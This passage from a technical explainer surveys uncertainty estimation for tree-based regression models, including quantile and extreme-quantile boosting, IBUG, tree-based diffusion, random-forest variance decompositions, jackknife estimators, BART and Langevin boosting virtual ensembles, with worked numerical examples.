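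Linear models show the same bias, and statisticians have derived its size. *Understanding the Under-Coverage Bias in Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) proves that a linear model of the α-quantile, fitted to n rows with d features, covers roughly α − (α − ½) d/n of new targets when d/n is small. With α = 0.9, 300 rows and 30 features, that is 0.86 instead of 0.90. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2025), in *Correcting the Coverage Bias of Quantile Regression*, simulated the same setting with 90 features and found more than 20% of targets above the predicted quantile, instead of the intended 10%. The bias arises because the model partly fits the noise in the training rows, and new rows have different noise. Boosted trees can fit noise much more closely than a linear model, though the formula does not carry over to them.

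One remedy is to train for a higher quantile level than the desired one. Gibbs and colleagues choose the level by leaving out one row at a time and counting how often the left-out target falls below its predicted quantile. Conformalised quantile regression instead shifts the fitted quantiles by an amount learned from held-out rows.

Neither remedy helps much if almost no targets lie beyond the level in question. In a table of 1,000 rows, only about one target should exceed its 0.999-quantile, and the pinball loss has nothing to learn from. Velthoen, Dombry and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient boosting for extreme quantile regression*, therefore assume a shape for the tail alone. They estimate a moderately high quantile, for example with a quantile forest, and boost the two parameters of a generalised Pareto distribution for the amounts by which targets exceed it. Extreme-value theory shows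 that this distribution approximates the tail of most distributions. An extreme quantile is then

Q(τ) ≈ Q(τ₀) + (σ/γ) · [ ((1 − τ)/(1 − τ₀))^(−γ) − 1 ]

where σ is the scale of the tail and γ its heaviness. If the 0.8-quantile of a house price is $400,000, σ is $30,000 and γ is 0.2, the 0.99-quantile is about $523,000. With a lighter tail, as γ approaches 0, it would be about $490,000. In simulations the method beat quantile forests, which cannot place any probability above the largest target in the table. *Generalized random forest for extreme quantile regression* (2025) follows a similar plan with a forest and a distribution for the maxima of blocks of data.

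### Neighbours in a trained boosted model

Brophy and Lowd's method, IBUG, gets a distribution from a boosted model already trained for point predictions. It leaves the model unchanged and uses its trees to find the k training rows most similar to a new input. The similarity of two rows is the number of trees in which they share a leaf. IBUG uses the spread of the k rows' targets as the noise level and takes the mean from the boosted model.

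Take a boosted model with three trees, each with a single threshold, at 1,900, 1,500 and 1,900 square feet. A new house of 1,700 square feet shares all three leaves with the houses of 1,600 and 1,800 square feet, two with the two smallest houses and one with the two largest. With k = 2, the neighbours are the houses that share all three leaves. They sold for $280,000 and $300,000, so their standard deviation is $10,000. With k = 4, the neighbours also include the two smallest houses, which sold for $200,000 and $220,000, and the standard deviation rises to $41,000. Because the result depends heavily on k, IBUG chooses k using held-out rows.

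In a comparison on 22 datasets where every method used a normal distribution, IBUG had a significantly better CRPS (lower is better) than NGBoost on 17 datasets and a worse CRPS on two. Against CatBoost's predicted variances, IBUG had nine wins and eight losses. Averaging the outputs of IBUG and CatBoost beat CatBoost alone on 18 datasets, which suggests that the two make different errors.

A tree model can also estimate the shape of the distribution from the neighbours' targets. On a wine-quality dataset, a smoothed histogram of these targets gave an NLL of 0.785, against 1.025 for CatBoost with a normal distribution. On a survey of medical spending, a Weibull distribution, which can be strongly skewed, lowered the NLL from 3.70 to −6.89. Such a large gain should be interpreted with care, because a Weibull density can rise without limit near zero, so a few tiny targets can produce extremely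 low NLLs.

IBUG predicts slowly because it goes through the training rows in every leaf the input reaches, and LightGBM sometimes puts over half of the training data in one leaf. Counting shared leaves in only the first trees made prediction 10 to 100 times faster. The scores stayed roughly stable until only 1–5% of the trees were used.

Sprangers and colleagues developed probabilistic gradient boosting machines (PGBM). As Brophy and Lowd describe it, PGBM treats each leaf value as a random quantity with its own mean and variance, estimated during training from the rows in the leaf. It combines the means and variances of the leaves that an input reaches across all the trees into one mean and one variance, and the user then chooses a distribution to match. The distribution need not be normal, but its mean and variance must determine its shape. IBUG beat PGBM on 11 of the 22 datasets and lost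 on two.

### Diffusion models built from trees

Diffusion models learn to turn random noise into realistic samples. *Treeffuser* (Beltran-Velez, Grande and colleagues, 2024) uses a diffusion model to generate possible target values for a row of a table, with boosted trees in place of the usual neural network.

For training, Treeffuser makes many noisy copies of each row. For each copy, it draws a noise level and a standard normal random number, then adds that number, scaled to the noise level, to the target. LightGBM learns to predict the random number from the noisy target, the noise level and the row's features, with squared error as the loss.

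To make a prediction, Treeffuser starts from pure noise and removes the estimated noise in about 50 small steps, adding a little fresh randomness at each. Suppose similar houses sell for either $200,000 or $400,000. Late in the process, a noisy value of $390,000 almost certainly came from a $400,000 sale, so the next steps move it up, and they move a value of $210,000 down. Repeating the procedure yields samples clustered around the two prices, with almost nothing between them. The user can compute any quantile, mean or probability from these samples.

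Beltran-Velez and colleagues trained the model on 10,000 synthetic rows in each of three tests. In one the number of peaks changed with the input, in another the targets piled up at a single value, and in the third two targets depended on each other. The samples matched the true distributions in all three. On ten real datasets, Treeffuser had the best CRPS, or tied for it, on nine. Some of the scores are:

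| Dataset | NGBoost, normal | Quantile regression | IBUG | Treeffuser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike (17,379 rows) | 71.5 | 18.5 | 18.8 | 16.0 |
| Wine (6,497) | 0.382 | 0.324 | 0.325 | 0.259 |
| Power (9,568) | 2.01 | 5.40 | 1.61 | 1.49 |
| Movies (7,415), in tens of millions | failed | 7.90 | 3.42 | 2.68 |
| Energy (768), two targets | 4.78 | not applicable | not applicable | 3.07 |

The tenth dataset, Kin8nm, went to a group of neural networks with normal outputs, with 0.036 against 0.059 for Treeffuser.

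A normal distribution fits retail sales poorly, because many products sell nothing on most days and a few sell in bursts. On five years of Walmart sales, Treeffuser had a CRPS of 0.644, compared with 0.686 for a version of NGBoost that predicts a Poisson distribution for counts and 0.711 for quantile regression. Treeffuser also came closest to the actual share of days without sales. Training on 112,000 rows took 53 seconds on a laptop.

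Beltran-Velez and colleagues also used the forecasts to decide how many units to stock. The simulated profit was about the same as with the Poisson model and far higher than with quantile regression. However, they assumed a profit margin of 50%, at which the best stock level is the median of demand, so the profits are little evidence of how well the forecasts describe the tails.

Koemen (2026) argues in *Conditioning Tree-Based Diffusions and Flows for Probabilistic Tabular Regression* that Treeffuser's settings suit neural networks better than trees. LightGBM groups each feature's values into a limited number of bins. The noisy target is one of the features, and the same bins must cover every noise level, even though its range is many times wider at high noise levels than at low ones. Koemen's system, DiffGBM, includes several remedies, such as rescaling the noisy target and modelling only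 the residuals from an ordinary LightGBM prediction, and tunes them separately for each dataset.

DiffGBM can also use flow matching, in which the trees learn a velocity that moves each random starting value towards a plausible target. Five steps with no added randomness are enough. Koemen compared these methods on 11 datasets by CRPS skill, which is 0 for a forecast that ignores the features and 1 for a perfect forecast. Times are averaged over ten of the datasets and cover generating 200 samples per test row, or the equivalent prediction.

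| Method | CRPS skill | Prediction time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| DiffGBM, retuned diffusion | 0.725 | 296 |
| DiffGBM, flow matching | 0.707 | 35 |
| Treeffuser | 0.699 | 183 |
| Quantile boosting (LightGBM) | 0.694 | 0.3 |
| IBUG | 0.679 | 2.9 |
| CatBoost, normal | 0.666 | 0.01 |
| NGBoost, normal | 0.626 | 0.04 |

The retuned diffusion model beat Treeffuser on all 11 datasets. Treeffuser's lead over quantile boosting is much smaller here than in its own paper, and quantile boosting takes only about 70 seconds in total, including training, with 24 to 49 models per dataset. For a single target whose distribution has no unusual shape, diffusion therefore gives a modest gain but takes a lot of computation per prediction.

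Other methods combine trees with diffusion or flows to generate tabular data instead. Koemen describes Forest-Diffusion, which uses XGBoost to generate whole rows of a table and fill in missing entries. TreeFlow, in *Trees to Flows and Back* (2026), uses a neural network that takes the regions of a decision tree as an input.

### Several targets at once

A seller may want to know both the price of a house and the number of weeks until it sells. Two separate quantile models would describe each on its own, but not the tendency of overpriced houses to take longer to sell. Quantiles do not extend easily to pairs of numbers, which have no natural order from low to high.

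Tomographic quantile forests avoid the problem by predicting one-dimensional projections of the targets, much as a CT scanner reconstructs an organ from X-rays taken at many angles. A projection is a weighted sum of the targets, such as 0.8 times the price plus 0.6 times the weeks, with both on a common scale. The method copies each training row several times, gives each copy a random direction, adds that direction to the features and trains one QRF++ forest to predict the projected target. For a new input, the forest predicts the projection's quantiles in many directions. An optimisation step then searches for a weighted set of points whose projections have the same quantiles.

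*Multivariate Uncertainty Quantification with Tomographic Quantile Forests* tests its forest on 20,000 synthetic rows whose two targets lie on the outline of a rectangle, leaving a hole in the middle of the distribution. When the rectangle was square, the forest's predictions had an energy distance of 0.043 from the true distribution, where energy distance measures the gap between two distributions. A single normal distribution scored 0.121 and a mixture of three normals scored 0.054, even though both were fitted directly to samples from the true distribution. Two samples from the true distribution differ by about 0.026. For a long, thin rectangle, the mixture did better than the forest, scoring 0.023 against 0.038.

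Results were less favourable on the only real dataset with two targets, where the task was to predict the longitude and latitude of Californian housing districts from seven features. The forest and a version of NGBoost with a two-dimensional normal distribution both had an energy score of about 0.215, compared with 0.244 for a forecast that ignores the features. Flexible shapes help only if the noise is non-normal and its shape can be predicted from the features.

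### What a wide band means

Like a predicted σ, the quantiles and samples from all of these methods describe how the targets vary around the function, not uncertainty about the function itself. If a leaf holds 100 sales spread evenly between $200,000 and $400,000, the predicted interval is wide even though the training data contains many similar houses.

A quantile forest can give a narrow prediction interval for a house unlike any in its training data. Every input lands in some leaf of every tree, and the weights on the training houses always sum to 1, so the forest returns a price distribution even for a converted windmill. If the windmill shares its leaves with four flats that sold for between $280,000 and $300,000, its interval is narrow. Meinshausen notes that a quantile forest can detect a price that is unusual for a house's features, but not unusual features.

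The bands contain some epistemic uncertainty, which the user cannot separate out. IBUG's standard deviation of $41,000 with four neighbours comes mostly from the houses' different floor areas, as does the σ that a single-threshold model learned for the same four houses. Brophy and Lowd consider their method well suited to aleatoric uncertainty, but acknowledge that choosing k and rescaling the variance on held-out rows fits both kinds of uncertainty together.

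The law of total variance splits the variance of a quantile forest's predicted distribution into the average variance within the leaves and the variance between the trees' predictions. In the two-tree example, the total variance is 3.64. The average variance within the two leaves is 3.61, and the variance between the two predictions, 5.67 and 6, is only 0.03. The width of the band reflects the sum, so a forest whose trees make very different predictions can produce the same band as one whose trees make similar predictions from noisy data. Telling these cases apart requires comparing the trees' predictions with each other.

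## What does disagreement among the trees of a forest measure?

Papers and software use three different variances to describe the uncertainty of a random forest, and often call whichever one they use "the uncertainty". In a forest of M trees, tree m sends an input x to a leaf whose training targets have mean μₘ and variance σₘ². The forest predicts μ̄, the average of the M means.

| Quantity | Formula | What it tells the user |
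|---|---|---|
| Tree-to-tree variance | (1/M) Σ (μₘ − μ̄)² | How far a randomly chosen tree's prediction tends to lie from the forest's |
| Within-leaf variance | (1/M) Σ σₘ² | How widely the targets vary among training rows that share a leaf with x |
| Sampling variance | Var(μ̄) over new training tables | How far the forest's prediction would move if one collected a new table of the same size and grew the forest again |

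When each tree is treated as an ensemble member, the law of total variance splits the total predictive variance into the tree-to-tree variance and the within-leaf variance. This sum does not include the sampling variance. *Random Forests as Statistical Procedures* (2026) similarly distinguishes variability from the forest's own randomisation from variability across repeated draws of the dataset.

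### How the three variances relate

Suppose a table has one feature, the true function is flat near x, and the noise variance is 4. The trees are fully grown, which means that they keep splitting until each leaf holds a single row. If the thresholds lie halfway between neighbouring rows, each tree predicts the target of the row nearest to x in its bootstrap sample. A bootstrap sample omits any given row with a probability of about 0.37. So 63% of the trees use the nearest row, 23% the second nearest, 9% the third nearest, and so on. These shares are the weights that the forest gives to the rows, and their squares sum to 0.46. With many trees, the variances are on average

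- within-leaf: 0
- tree-to-tree: 4 × (1 − 0.46) = 2.15
- sampling: 4 × 0.46 = 1.85

The tree-to-tree variance and the sampling variance add up to 4, which is the variance of one tree's prediction over new tables. Averaging removes the tree-to-tree variance and leaves the sampling variance. The trees can therefore disagree strongly even when the forest is very stable. If each of 500 trees used a different row, the tree-to-tree variance would be about 4, but the variance of the forest's average would be only 4/500 = 0.008.

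More rows would not change the figures of 2.15 and 1.85, because each tree would still use one noisy target. Epistemic uncertainty should shrink with more data, so neither figure measures only that here. With several features, random feature choices usually spread the weights over more rows, which lowers the sampling variance.

Wager, Hastie and Efron (2013), in *Confidence Intervals for Random Forests*, use a formula from Breiman for the same relationship. The sampling variance of a forest is ρv, where v is the variance of a single tree and ρ is the correlation between trees. In the example, v is 4 and ρ is 0.46. Wager, Hastie and Efron measured both quantities on the California housing data, which has 20,460 rows and eight features. When the trees could choose from many features at each node, they resembled each other and ρ was high. When they could choose from very few, v rose sharply.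 The sampling variance was lowest with four candidate features per node, and the prediction error was lowest with five.

### Leaf size and the split

Suppose a leaf holds k rows, the function is flat across the leaf and the noise variance is s². As in the earlier example with four sales, the expected variance within the leaf is smaller than the noise variance, at s²(k − 1)/k, and the leaf's mean has a variance of s²/k. The tree-to-tree variance can reach about s²/k if the trees use entirely different rows, and it is lower if they share rows. For s² = 4:

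| Rows per leaf | Within-leaf variance | Tree-to-tree variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | up to 4 |
| 2 | 2 | up to 2 |
| 5 | 3.2 | up to 0.8 |
| 10 | 3.6 | up to 0.4 |
| 100 | 3.96 | up to 0.04 |

The noise is the same in every line. If we label the within-leaf variance aleatoric and the tree-to-tree variance epistemic, all the uncertainty of a forest of fully grown trees counts as epistemic, even if noise is the only cause. A user who relied on these labels would collect more rows of the same kind, and the estimate would not improve.

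The total is also too low. In every line the two terms add up to at most 4, but the correct variance for the next target is 4 plus the sampling variance. For the fully grown forest with one feature, the law of total variance gives 0 + 2.15 = 2.15, while the correct value is 4 + 1.85 = 5.85. In practice the within-leaf variance is often even lower, because trees choose their thresholds to group similar targets.

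Dividing by k − 1 instead of k removes the bias of the within-leaf variance when the thresholds do not depend on the targets, but this is impossible for a leaf with one row. Larger leaves give a better noise estimate but make the fitted function coarser. *Unveil the unseen* (2022) examines this trade-off on data where the feature X lies between 0 and 10 and the target is X plus noise with variance 1, and concludes that a noisy dataset has an optimal minimum leaf size.

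The best leaf size is easy to estimate for a single tree. With 100 evenly spaced rows, a leaf of k rows covers k/10 units of X. The noise in its mean has a variance of 1/k, and predicting a single value across the slope adds an average squared error of (k/10)²/12. The sum of the two is smallest at about eight rows per leaf, or about 39 with 1,000 rows in total. A forest also averages over trees, so for accuracy alone it can use smaller leaves than a single tree, but these smaller leaves give the worst noise estimates.

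### Can a forest estimate aleatoric uncertainty?

*Algorithm Runtime Prediction* (2012) applies the law of total variance to forests that predict how long a program will take to solve a hard problem, such as finding the shortest tour through a set of cities. Each leaf stores the mean and variance of its training targets, and the forest's total variance is the average within-leaf variance plus the variance of the means across trees. The paper uses ten trees and by default stops splitting a node once it holds fewer than five rows. The variance within a four-row leaf is on average three quarters of the noise variance. To avoid zero variance in small leaves, the method raises any stored variance below 0.01 to 0.01. The user sets this minimum, so it doesn't measure the noise.

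The trees all train on the full table and differ in the features available at each node and in the position of the thresholds. They draw each threshold at random from the gap between two rows, whereas an ordinary tree places it halfway. For example, the houses of 1,800 and 2,000 square feet lie in leaves with average prices of $290,000 and $390,000. A new house of 1,850 square feet falls into the cheaper leaf in 75% of the trees, so the forest predicts $315,000 with a tree-to-tree standard deviation of about $43,000. The standard deviation is $50,000 at 1,900 square feet and zero at 1,800. Within a gap, the disagreement grows with the distance from the nearest row, as epistemic uncertainty should.

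Malinin and colleagues take the opposite view, writing that regression forests can estimate only epistemic uncertainty because they do not yield a predicted variance. This is correct for an ordinary forest that returns one number per tree, and storing variances would not help if every leaf held one row. However, they limited their trees to a depth of 10, which allows at most 1,024 leaves. On their largest dataset, with 515,345 rows, the average leaf must hold several hundred rows, and the variance of those targets would be a usable estimate of the noise plus any variation of the function across the leaf. On Boston housing, with 506 rows, the same depth allows nearly every row its own leaf, and the stored variances would be close to zero. A forest can therefore estimate aleatoric uncertainty if its leaves are large enough and the software keeps the targets or their variance.

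In classification, small leaves can have the reverse effect. Shaker and Hüllermeier (2020), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Random Forests*, apply the entropy split to forests of 50 trees and estimate the probability of a class in a leaf as (rows of that class + 1) / (all rows + number of classes). With two classes, a leaf with a single row gives that row's class a probability of 2/3, so the entropy is 0.92 bits out of a possible 1. If all trees agree on 2/3, the whole 0.92 counts as aleatoric, although the cause is a lack of data.

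Their alternative measure is based on which class probabilities remain plausible given the rows in a leaf. With one row of each class, epistemic uncertainty is 0.62 and aleatoric uncertainty is 0.38. With 50 rows of each class, epistemic uncertainty falls to about 0.18 and aleatoric uncertainty rises to about 0.82. The measure therefore distinguishes a leaf with little evidence from one with strong evidence that the classes are mixed.

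### Estimating the sampling variance

Nobody can collect hundreds of new tables to see how the forest's average changes. Wager and colleagues estimate the sampling variance from the trees that the forest already contains, provided that each tree records its bootstrap sample. Their preferred estimator is the infinitesimal jackknife:

V_IJ = Σᵢ Cov(Nᵢ, μₘ)²

Here Nᵢ is the number of copies of row i in a tree's bootstrap sample, and the covariance is taken over the trees. If trees with extra copies of a particular sale predict higher prices for x, the forest's prediction depends on that sale and would change if the sale were missing from the table. The sum adds up this dependence over all n rows.

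The ordinary jackknife compares the whole forest with the trees that never saw row i, whose average prediction is μ̄₋ᵢ:

V_J = ((n − 1)/n) Σᵢ (μ̄₋ᵢ − μ̄)²

A tree without any thresholds predicts the average of its bootstrap sample, which makes it a simple check. For the six houses, with a variance of 5,522 in squared thousands of dollars, the infinitesimal jackknife gives 5,522/6 = 920 in the limit of many trees, and the jackknife gives 5,522/5 = 1,104. These are the two textbook estimates of the variance of an average, with n and n − 1 in the denominator.

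With a limited number of trees, random differences between them inflate both the jackknife and the infinitesimal jackknife estimates of sampling variance. For the infinitesimal jackknife, the excess is about n times the tree-to-tree variance divided by the number of trees, where n is the number of training rows. With 1,000 rows, a tree-to-tree variance of 2 and 500 trees, the excess is about 4, which could easily be larger than the sampling variance. The jackknife's excess is about 1.7 times as large. Wager and colleagues show that after subtracting this predictable excess, the number of trees needs to grow only in proportion to n, instead of n to the power 1.5.

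Even with unlimited trees, the jackknife tends to overestimate the variance and the infinitesimal jackknife to underestimate it. In a simulation with a cosine function and 50 rows, their biases were +0.14 and −0.15, and the average of the two estimates had a bias of −0.01. The infinitesimal jackknife still had the lowest mean squared error, at 0.11 against 0.20 for the average, because it varied less from run to run. *Asymptotic Theory for Random Forests* (2014) proved for a large class of forests that the predictions converge to the true function as the number of rows grows and that the infinitesimal jackknife can estimate their variance.

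A standard error from either method describes the forest's average, so an interval built from it is not a prediction interval for a new target. Wager and colleagues trained a forest on 314 cars to predict miles per gallon and tested it on another 78. For many cars, an interval of one standard error on either side of the prediction missed the observed value, which they attribute partly to noise that the seven features cannot explain. The standard errors also do not track the actual errors exactly. The forest's prediction for the 1982 Dodge Rampage, a cross between a car and a pickup truck, was almost perfect at about 32 miles per gallon, but its standard error was 2. Wager and colleagues suggest that some trees grouped it with cars and others with trucks.

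### The spread between whole forests

Some studies train or assemble several forests and use the spread of their predictions as the epistemic uncertainty. The result depends on whether the forests use different data. Malinin and colleagues divided one forest of 1,000 trees into ten parts of 100. All ten parts come from the same training data, and given that data the trees are independent, so the variance of an average of 100 trees is a hundredth of the tree-to-tree variance. The variance of the average would approach zero if each part had more and more trees, although the forest would have no more information about the function.

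*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) shows this collapse on a toy regression problem, using groups of ten forests with 1 to 64 trees per forest and a maximum depth of 3. The epistemic estimate fell steadily as the number of trees increased, particularly between the training points. Dividing every input's variance by 100 doesn't change their order, apart from random error, so the spread may still be useful for ranking inputs. But it is far too small to serve as the epistemic term in a total variance.

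The spread among forests does not shrink to zero if each forest trains on its own bootstrap sample of the table, because it then includes the effect of changing the data. It approximates the sampling variance, plus a small remainder from the limited number of trees. Wager and colleagues usually advise against this approach because it needs so many trees. *Modelling magnetic material properties with uncertainty-aware neural networks* uses it anyway, with 200 forests of fully grown trees, or 20,000 trees in total, for each of two properties, the magnetisation and the anisotropy field (a measure of how strongly a magnet resists a change of direction). The dataset has 1,519 measurements of about 300 compositions, most of them measured at five temperatures.

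The paper treats disagreement among the trees as epistemic uncertainty only, but adds that other formulations of a random forest could represent both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Its forests use fully grown trees, which have almost no variance within their leaves, so storing the leaf variances would add little.

In a separate test on Curie temperatures, above which a material loses its magnetism, bagged forests had a root mean squared error of 125 K, but their typical predicted standard deviation, which omits the noise, was only 45 K. Their intervals missed the intended coverage by 0.25 on average. For a neural network that estimates both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, the gap was 0.04 with the total uncertainty but 0.26 with the epistemic part alone. An epistemic estimate should be smaller than the prediction errors when the data are noisy, so poor coverage alone does not prove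 that the spread is wrong. It does show that the spread alone is a poor basis for prediction intervals.

The spread still ranked predictions well by their error. As the researchers discarded the most uncertain predictions, the error of the rest fell faster for the bagged forests than for the neural network or a Gaussian process, a method that predicts from the distances between inputs. This doesn't show that the spread measures only epistemic uncertainty, because noise in the training targets also makes fully grown trees disagree.

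### BART

In a forest, leaf size settles how much of the uncertainty appears as noise. Bayesian additive regression trees (BART) instead estimate the function and the noise level together. Chipman, George and McCulloch (2008), in *BART*, describe the target as

y = g₁(x) + g₂(x) + … + g₂₀₀(x) + noise

where each g is a small tree and the noise is normal with the same standard deviation σ everywhere. As in a boosted model, a single tree is not a complete member, so comparing the trees with each other would tell us nothing about uncertainty.

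Prior distributions, which describe what is plausible before seeing the data, keep each tree small:

- **Tree size.** A node at depth d splits with probability 0.95/(1 + d)². The first node therefore splits with probability 0.95 and its children with probability 0.24 each. Most trees have two or three leaves, but larger ones remain possible if the data require them.
- **Leaf values.** These follow a normal distribution around zero. By default, its standard deviation is the range of the targets divided by 4√200. For house prices between $200,000 and $400,000, that is about $3,500 per tree.
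- **Noise.** The prior for σ gives a probability of 90% to values below a rough overestimate, such as the standard deviation of the errors of a linear regression.

The fitting algorithm draws samples from the posterior. It takes each tree in turn, subtracts the predictions of the other 199 from the targets, and proposes one small change to the tree, such as adding a split, removing one or moving a threshold. It accepts the change with a probability that depends on how well the new tree fits and how plausible it is under the prior. It then draws new leaf values. After updating all 200 trees, it draws a new σ from the remaining errors. Chipman and colleagues typically discarded the first 200 rounds and kept the next 1,000.

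Each retained round provides a complete function fₛ and a noise level σₛ, so it counts as one member of the ensemble. The epistemic uncertainty at x is the variance of the values fₛ(x), and the aleatoric uncertainty is the average of σₛ². If the values fₛ(x) for a house have a standard deviation of $15,000 and the average σₛ² corresponds to a noise standard deviation of $40,000, the total variance is 225 + 1,600 = 1,825 in squared thousands of dollars, and the total standard deviation is about $42,700. To build a prediction interval, one can draw a target from a normal distribution with mean fₛ(x) and variance σₛ² for each round and take the quantiles of the draws. *Local Gaussian process extrapolation for BART models with applications to causal inference* (Wang, He and Hahn, 2022) uses this procedure and replaces constant leaf values with Gaussian processes for inputs outside the training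 range.

BART separates aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty in a more principled way than a forest does, because its prior discourages the trees from fitting noise and σ accounts for the variation they leave unexplained. The quality of this separation still depends on the prior, the noise model and the sampling algorithm. Estimating uncertainty this way does not seem to reduce accuracy. Chipman and colleagues tuned random forests and boosted models on each of 42 datasets. BART with default settings predicted about as well as these models, and tuned BART predicted better than both.

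### BART with noise that varies

A constant σ gives every input the same aleatoric uncertainty. Pratola, Chipman and colleagues (2017), in *Heteroscedastic BART Via Multiplicative Regression Trees*, point out that this assumption can distort the mean as well as the intervals, since the trees may overfit rows in noisy regions. Their model, HBART, keeps the sum of 200 trees for the mean and adds a product of 40 trees for the variance:

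s²(x) = h₁(x) · h₂(x) · … · h₄₀(x)

Each h is a tree with positive leaf values, so the variance cannot be negative. The variance trees have their own thresholds and can use different features from the mean trees. When HBART updates the mean, it gives each row a weight of 1/s²(x), so noisy rows count less.

They tested it on 500 simulated rows with one feature x between 0 and 1, a mean of 4x² and a noise standard deviation of 0.2e²ˣ, which rises from 0.2 to 1.48. The best constant noise level for these data is about 0.73, which is more than three times too large at x = 0. At x = 1, a 95% interval built from it would contain only about two thirds of the targets. On a second simulated dataset, HBART's predicted percentiles roughly matched the distribution of the targets, but ordinary BART's did not.

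In 1,000 used-car sales, the spread of prices appeared to change abruptly around model year 2007. Taking the logarithm of the price did not remove the change, so a simple transformation of the target could not replace a variance model.

*Bayesian Additive Regression Trees With Parametric Models of Heteroskedasticity* (Bleich and Kapelner, 2014) uses a simpler variance model, in which the logarithm of the noise variance is a linear function of features the user chooses in advance. This gave more appropriate intervals than constant noise when the noise varied, but the user has to know which features matter. *StochTree* (2025), a software package for R and Python, can model the variance with a forest, which the user switches on by setting its number of trees above zero.

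Heteroscedastic BART can still fit noise as part of the mean function, or the reverse. In HBART, a setting called κ controls how strongly the prior pulls the leaf values of the mean trees towards zero. A small κ allows a complicated mean function and favours nearly constant noise, while a large κ favours a smooth mean and noise that varies more. HBART can therefore fit the same scattered prices as a detailed pattern or as a noisy region, depending on κ. Squared error on held-out rows measures only the accuracy of the mean, so Pratola and colleagues choose κ by comparing the whole predicted distribution with the held-out targets.

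## How can a boosted model estimate its own lack of knowledge?

A boosted model's trees cannot serve as members of an ensemble, because each one only corrects those before it. For the largest of the six houses, the first tree adds 9.3 thousand dollars to the starting average, the second adds 8.4, and later trees add less as the remaining error shrinks. The variance of these contributions reflects the course of training, so it would be high for any house whose price is far from the average, even if the training data held thousands of similar sales. Malinin and colleagues therefore compare three ways of obtaining several complete models.

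### Several runs with different random seeds

The simplest way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train several models with stochastic gradient boosting, which fits each new tree to a random subset of the rows, and give each model a different random seed. Malinin and colleagues trained ten such models of 1,000 trees each, using half of the rows for every tree. Each model predicts a mean and a noise level, as in the section on normal noise, and the law of total variance splits the total uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts.

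The spread between the runs doesn't necessarily match the epistemic uncertainty. In the leaf with 100 sales and a noise variance of 1,600, the epistemic variance should be 16. If all trees use the same thresholds, the runs differ only in the rows that each tree uses. The average price of a random half of the sales has a variance of 16 around the average of all 100. But each tree closes only a fraction ε (the learning rate) of the remaining gap, so the random errors of successive trees largely cancel. Across runs, the final prediction has a variance of 16 · ε/(2 − ε), which is 0.84 at a learning rate of 0.1 and 0.08 at 0.01. A lower learning rate therefore reduces the spread even though the data are the same. In practice the thresholds also vary between runs, which adds some disagreement.

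Another option is to draw the rows once per model, as Wizgall and colleagues do with groups of 5 to 25 NGBoost models. In the same leaf, if each member uses 80 of the 100 sales, the variance between the members' predictions is 20 when the rows are drawn with replacement and 4 without. Wizgall and colleagues' automatic search could choose either kind of draw and any share of the rows between 60% and 95%. It compared settings by the NLL of held-out targets under the total variance, so it did not reward a correct split of that variance into aleatoric and epistemic parts.

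### Langevin boosting

Ordinary boosting moves towards the model with the lowest loss. Stochastic gradient Langevin boosting, an algorithm by Ustimenko and Prokhorenkova, adds random noise to the updates, so the model keeps moving around the minimum. A prediction determined by many rows stays close to its best value, because the loss rises steeply on both sides. When few rows determine a prediction, it drifts further because the loss is almost flat. With noise of the right strength, the time the model spends near each state is proportional to that state's posterior probability.

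Each round of boosting changes in two ways:

1. The algorithm adds random normal noise to every row's gradient before it fits the tree. The variance of the noise is inversely proportional to βε, where β is a setting called the inverse temperature.
2. It shrinks the current model slightly before adding the new tree: F_new(x) = (1 − γε) F_old(x) + ε h(x).

After many rounds, the probability of finding the model in a state θ, which stands for all its leaf values, is proportional to

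exp(−β L(θ) − βγ ‖Γθ‖²)

where L is the average NLL over the N training rows and Γ is a matrix that depends on how the algorithm builds its trees. Malinin and colleagues set β = N and γ = 1/(2N). Then βL is the negative log-likelihood of the whole table, and the other term becomes ½‖Γθ‖², which corresponds to a normal prior on the leaf values. The product of likelihood and prior is the posterior, up to a constant.

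A model that consists of one number, the average price of the 100 sales, shows why β matters. If the learning rate is small and we ignore the weak pull of the prior, the number fluctuates with a variance of 1,600/β. At β = 100 this is 16, the correct epistemic variance, while β = 25 would give 64 and β = 400 would give 4. Unlike in the calculation for stochastic boosting, the variance doesn't depend on the learning rate. With 1,000 rows and a learning rate of 0.1, shrinkage multiplies the model by 0.99995 each round, which reduces the first tree's contribution by about 5% over 1,000 rounds.

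Each run yields one draw from the posterior, so an ensemble of ten needs ten runs. CatBoost offers this method as its posterior-sampling mode. Wizgall and colleagues use this mode and also resample the rows for each member, which risks counting the same uncertainty twice. In the leaf with 80 sales, bootstrap resampling gives the members a variance of 20, and Langevin noise suited to 80 rows adds another 20, while the correct value is 16.

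Malinin and colleagues got similar results from ensembles of stochastic models and ensembles of Langevin models, although only the Langevin models have a Bayesian justification. On the protein dataset, a single model of either kind had a negative log-likelihood (NLL) of 2.73. Ensembles of ten reached 2.61 with stochastic models and 2.64 with Langevin models.

### Virtual ensembles

Training ten models takes ten times as much computation as training one. Malinin and colleagues avoid this by building the ensemble from a single Langevin model of 1,000 trees. They use its first 550 trees as one member, its first 600 as the next, and so on in steps of 50 up to all 1,000, which gives ten members. They skip the first half of the run because the random training process has not yet settled there.

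A virtual ensemble needs no extra training, and prediction takes about as long as for one model. The program adds up the outputs of the 1,000 trees anyway, so it can record the running total at ten points along the way. It must also undo some of the shrinkage in these totals, because training keeps shrinking the early trees as later ones are added. With 1,000 rows and a learning rate of 0.1, the total after 550 trees must be multiplied by 1.023.

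The disadvantage is that neighbouring members share most of their trees. In the one-number model, if each round closes a fraction ε of the gap to the average, the correlation between two versions 50 rounds apart is (1 − ε)⁵⁰. The variance among ten members then falls short of the correct epistemic variance by an amount that depends on the learning rate:

| Learning rate | Correlation between neighbouring members | Average variance among ten members, as a share of the correct value |
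|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 90% |
| 0.01 | 0.61 | 67% |
| 0.001 | 0.95 | 15% |

Ten independent members would also reach 90%, because the formula divides by M. These are the three learning rates that Malinin and colleagues tried for each dataset. Real models probably do worse than the table suggests, since a tree with at most a few dozen leaves changes the fine details of the function only slowly.

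At low learning rates, unfinished training can also make the members differ. The most expensive of the six houses starts with a residual of 103.3. At a learning rate of 0.001, even a model whose trees can isolate this house still has a residual of about 60 after 550 trees and 38 after 1,000. The members therefore disagree by more than $20,000, and would still do so if the table contained a thousand identical sales at that price.

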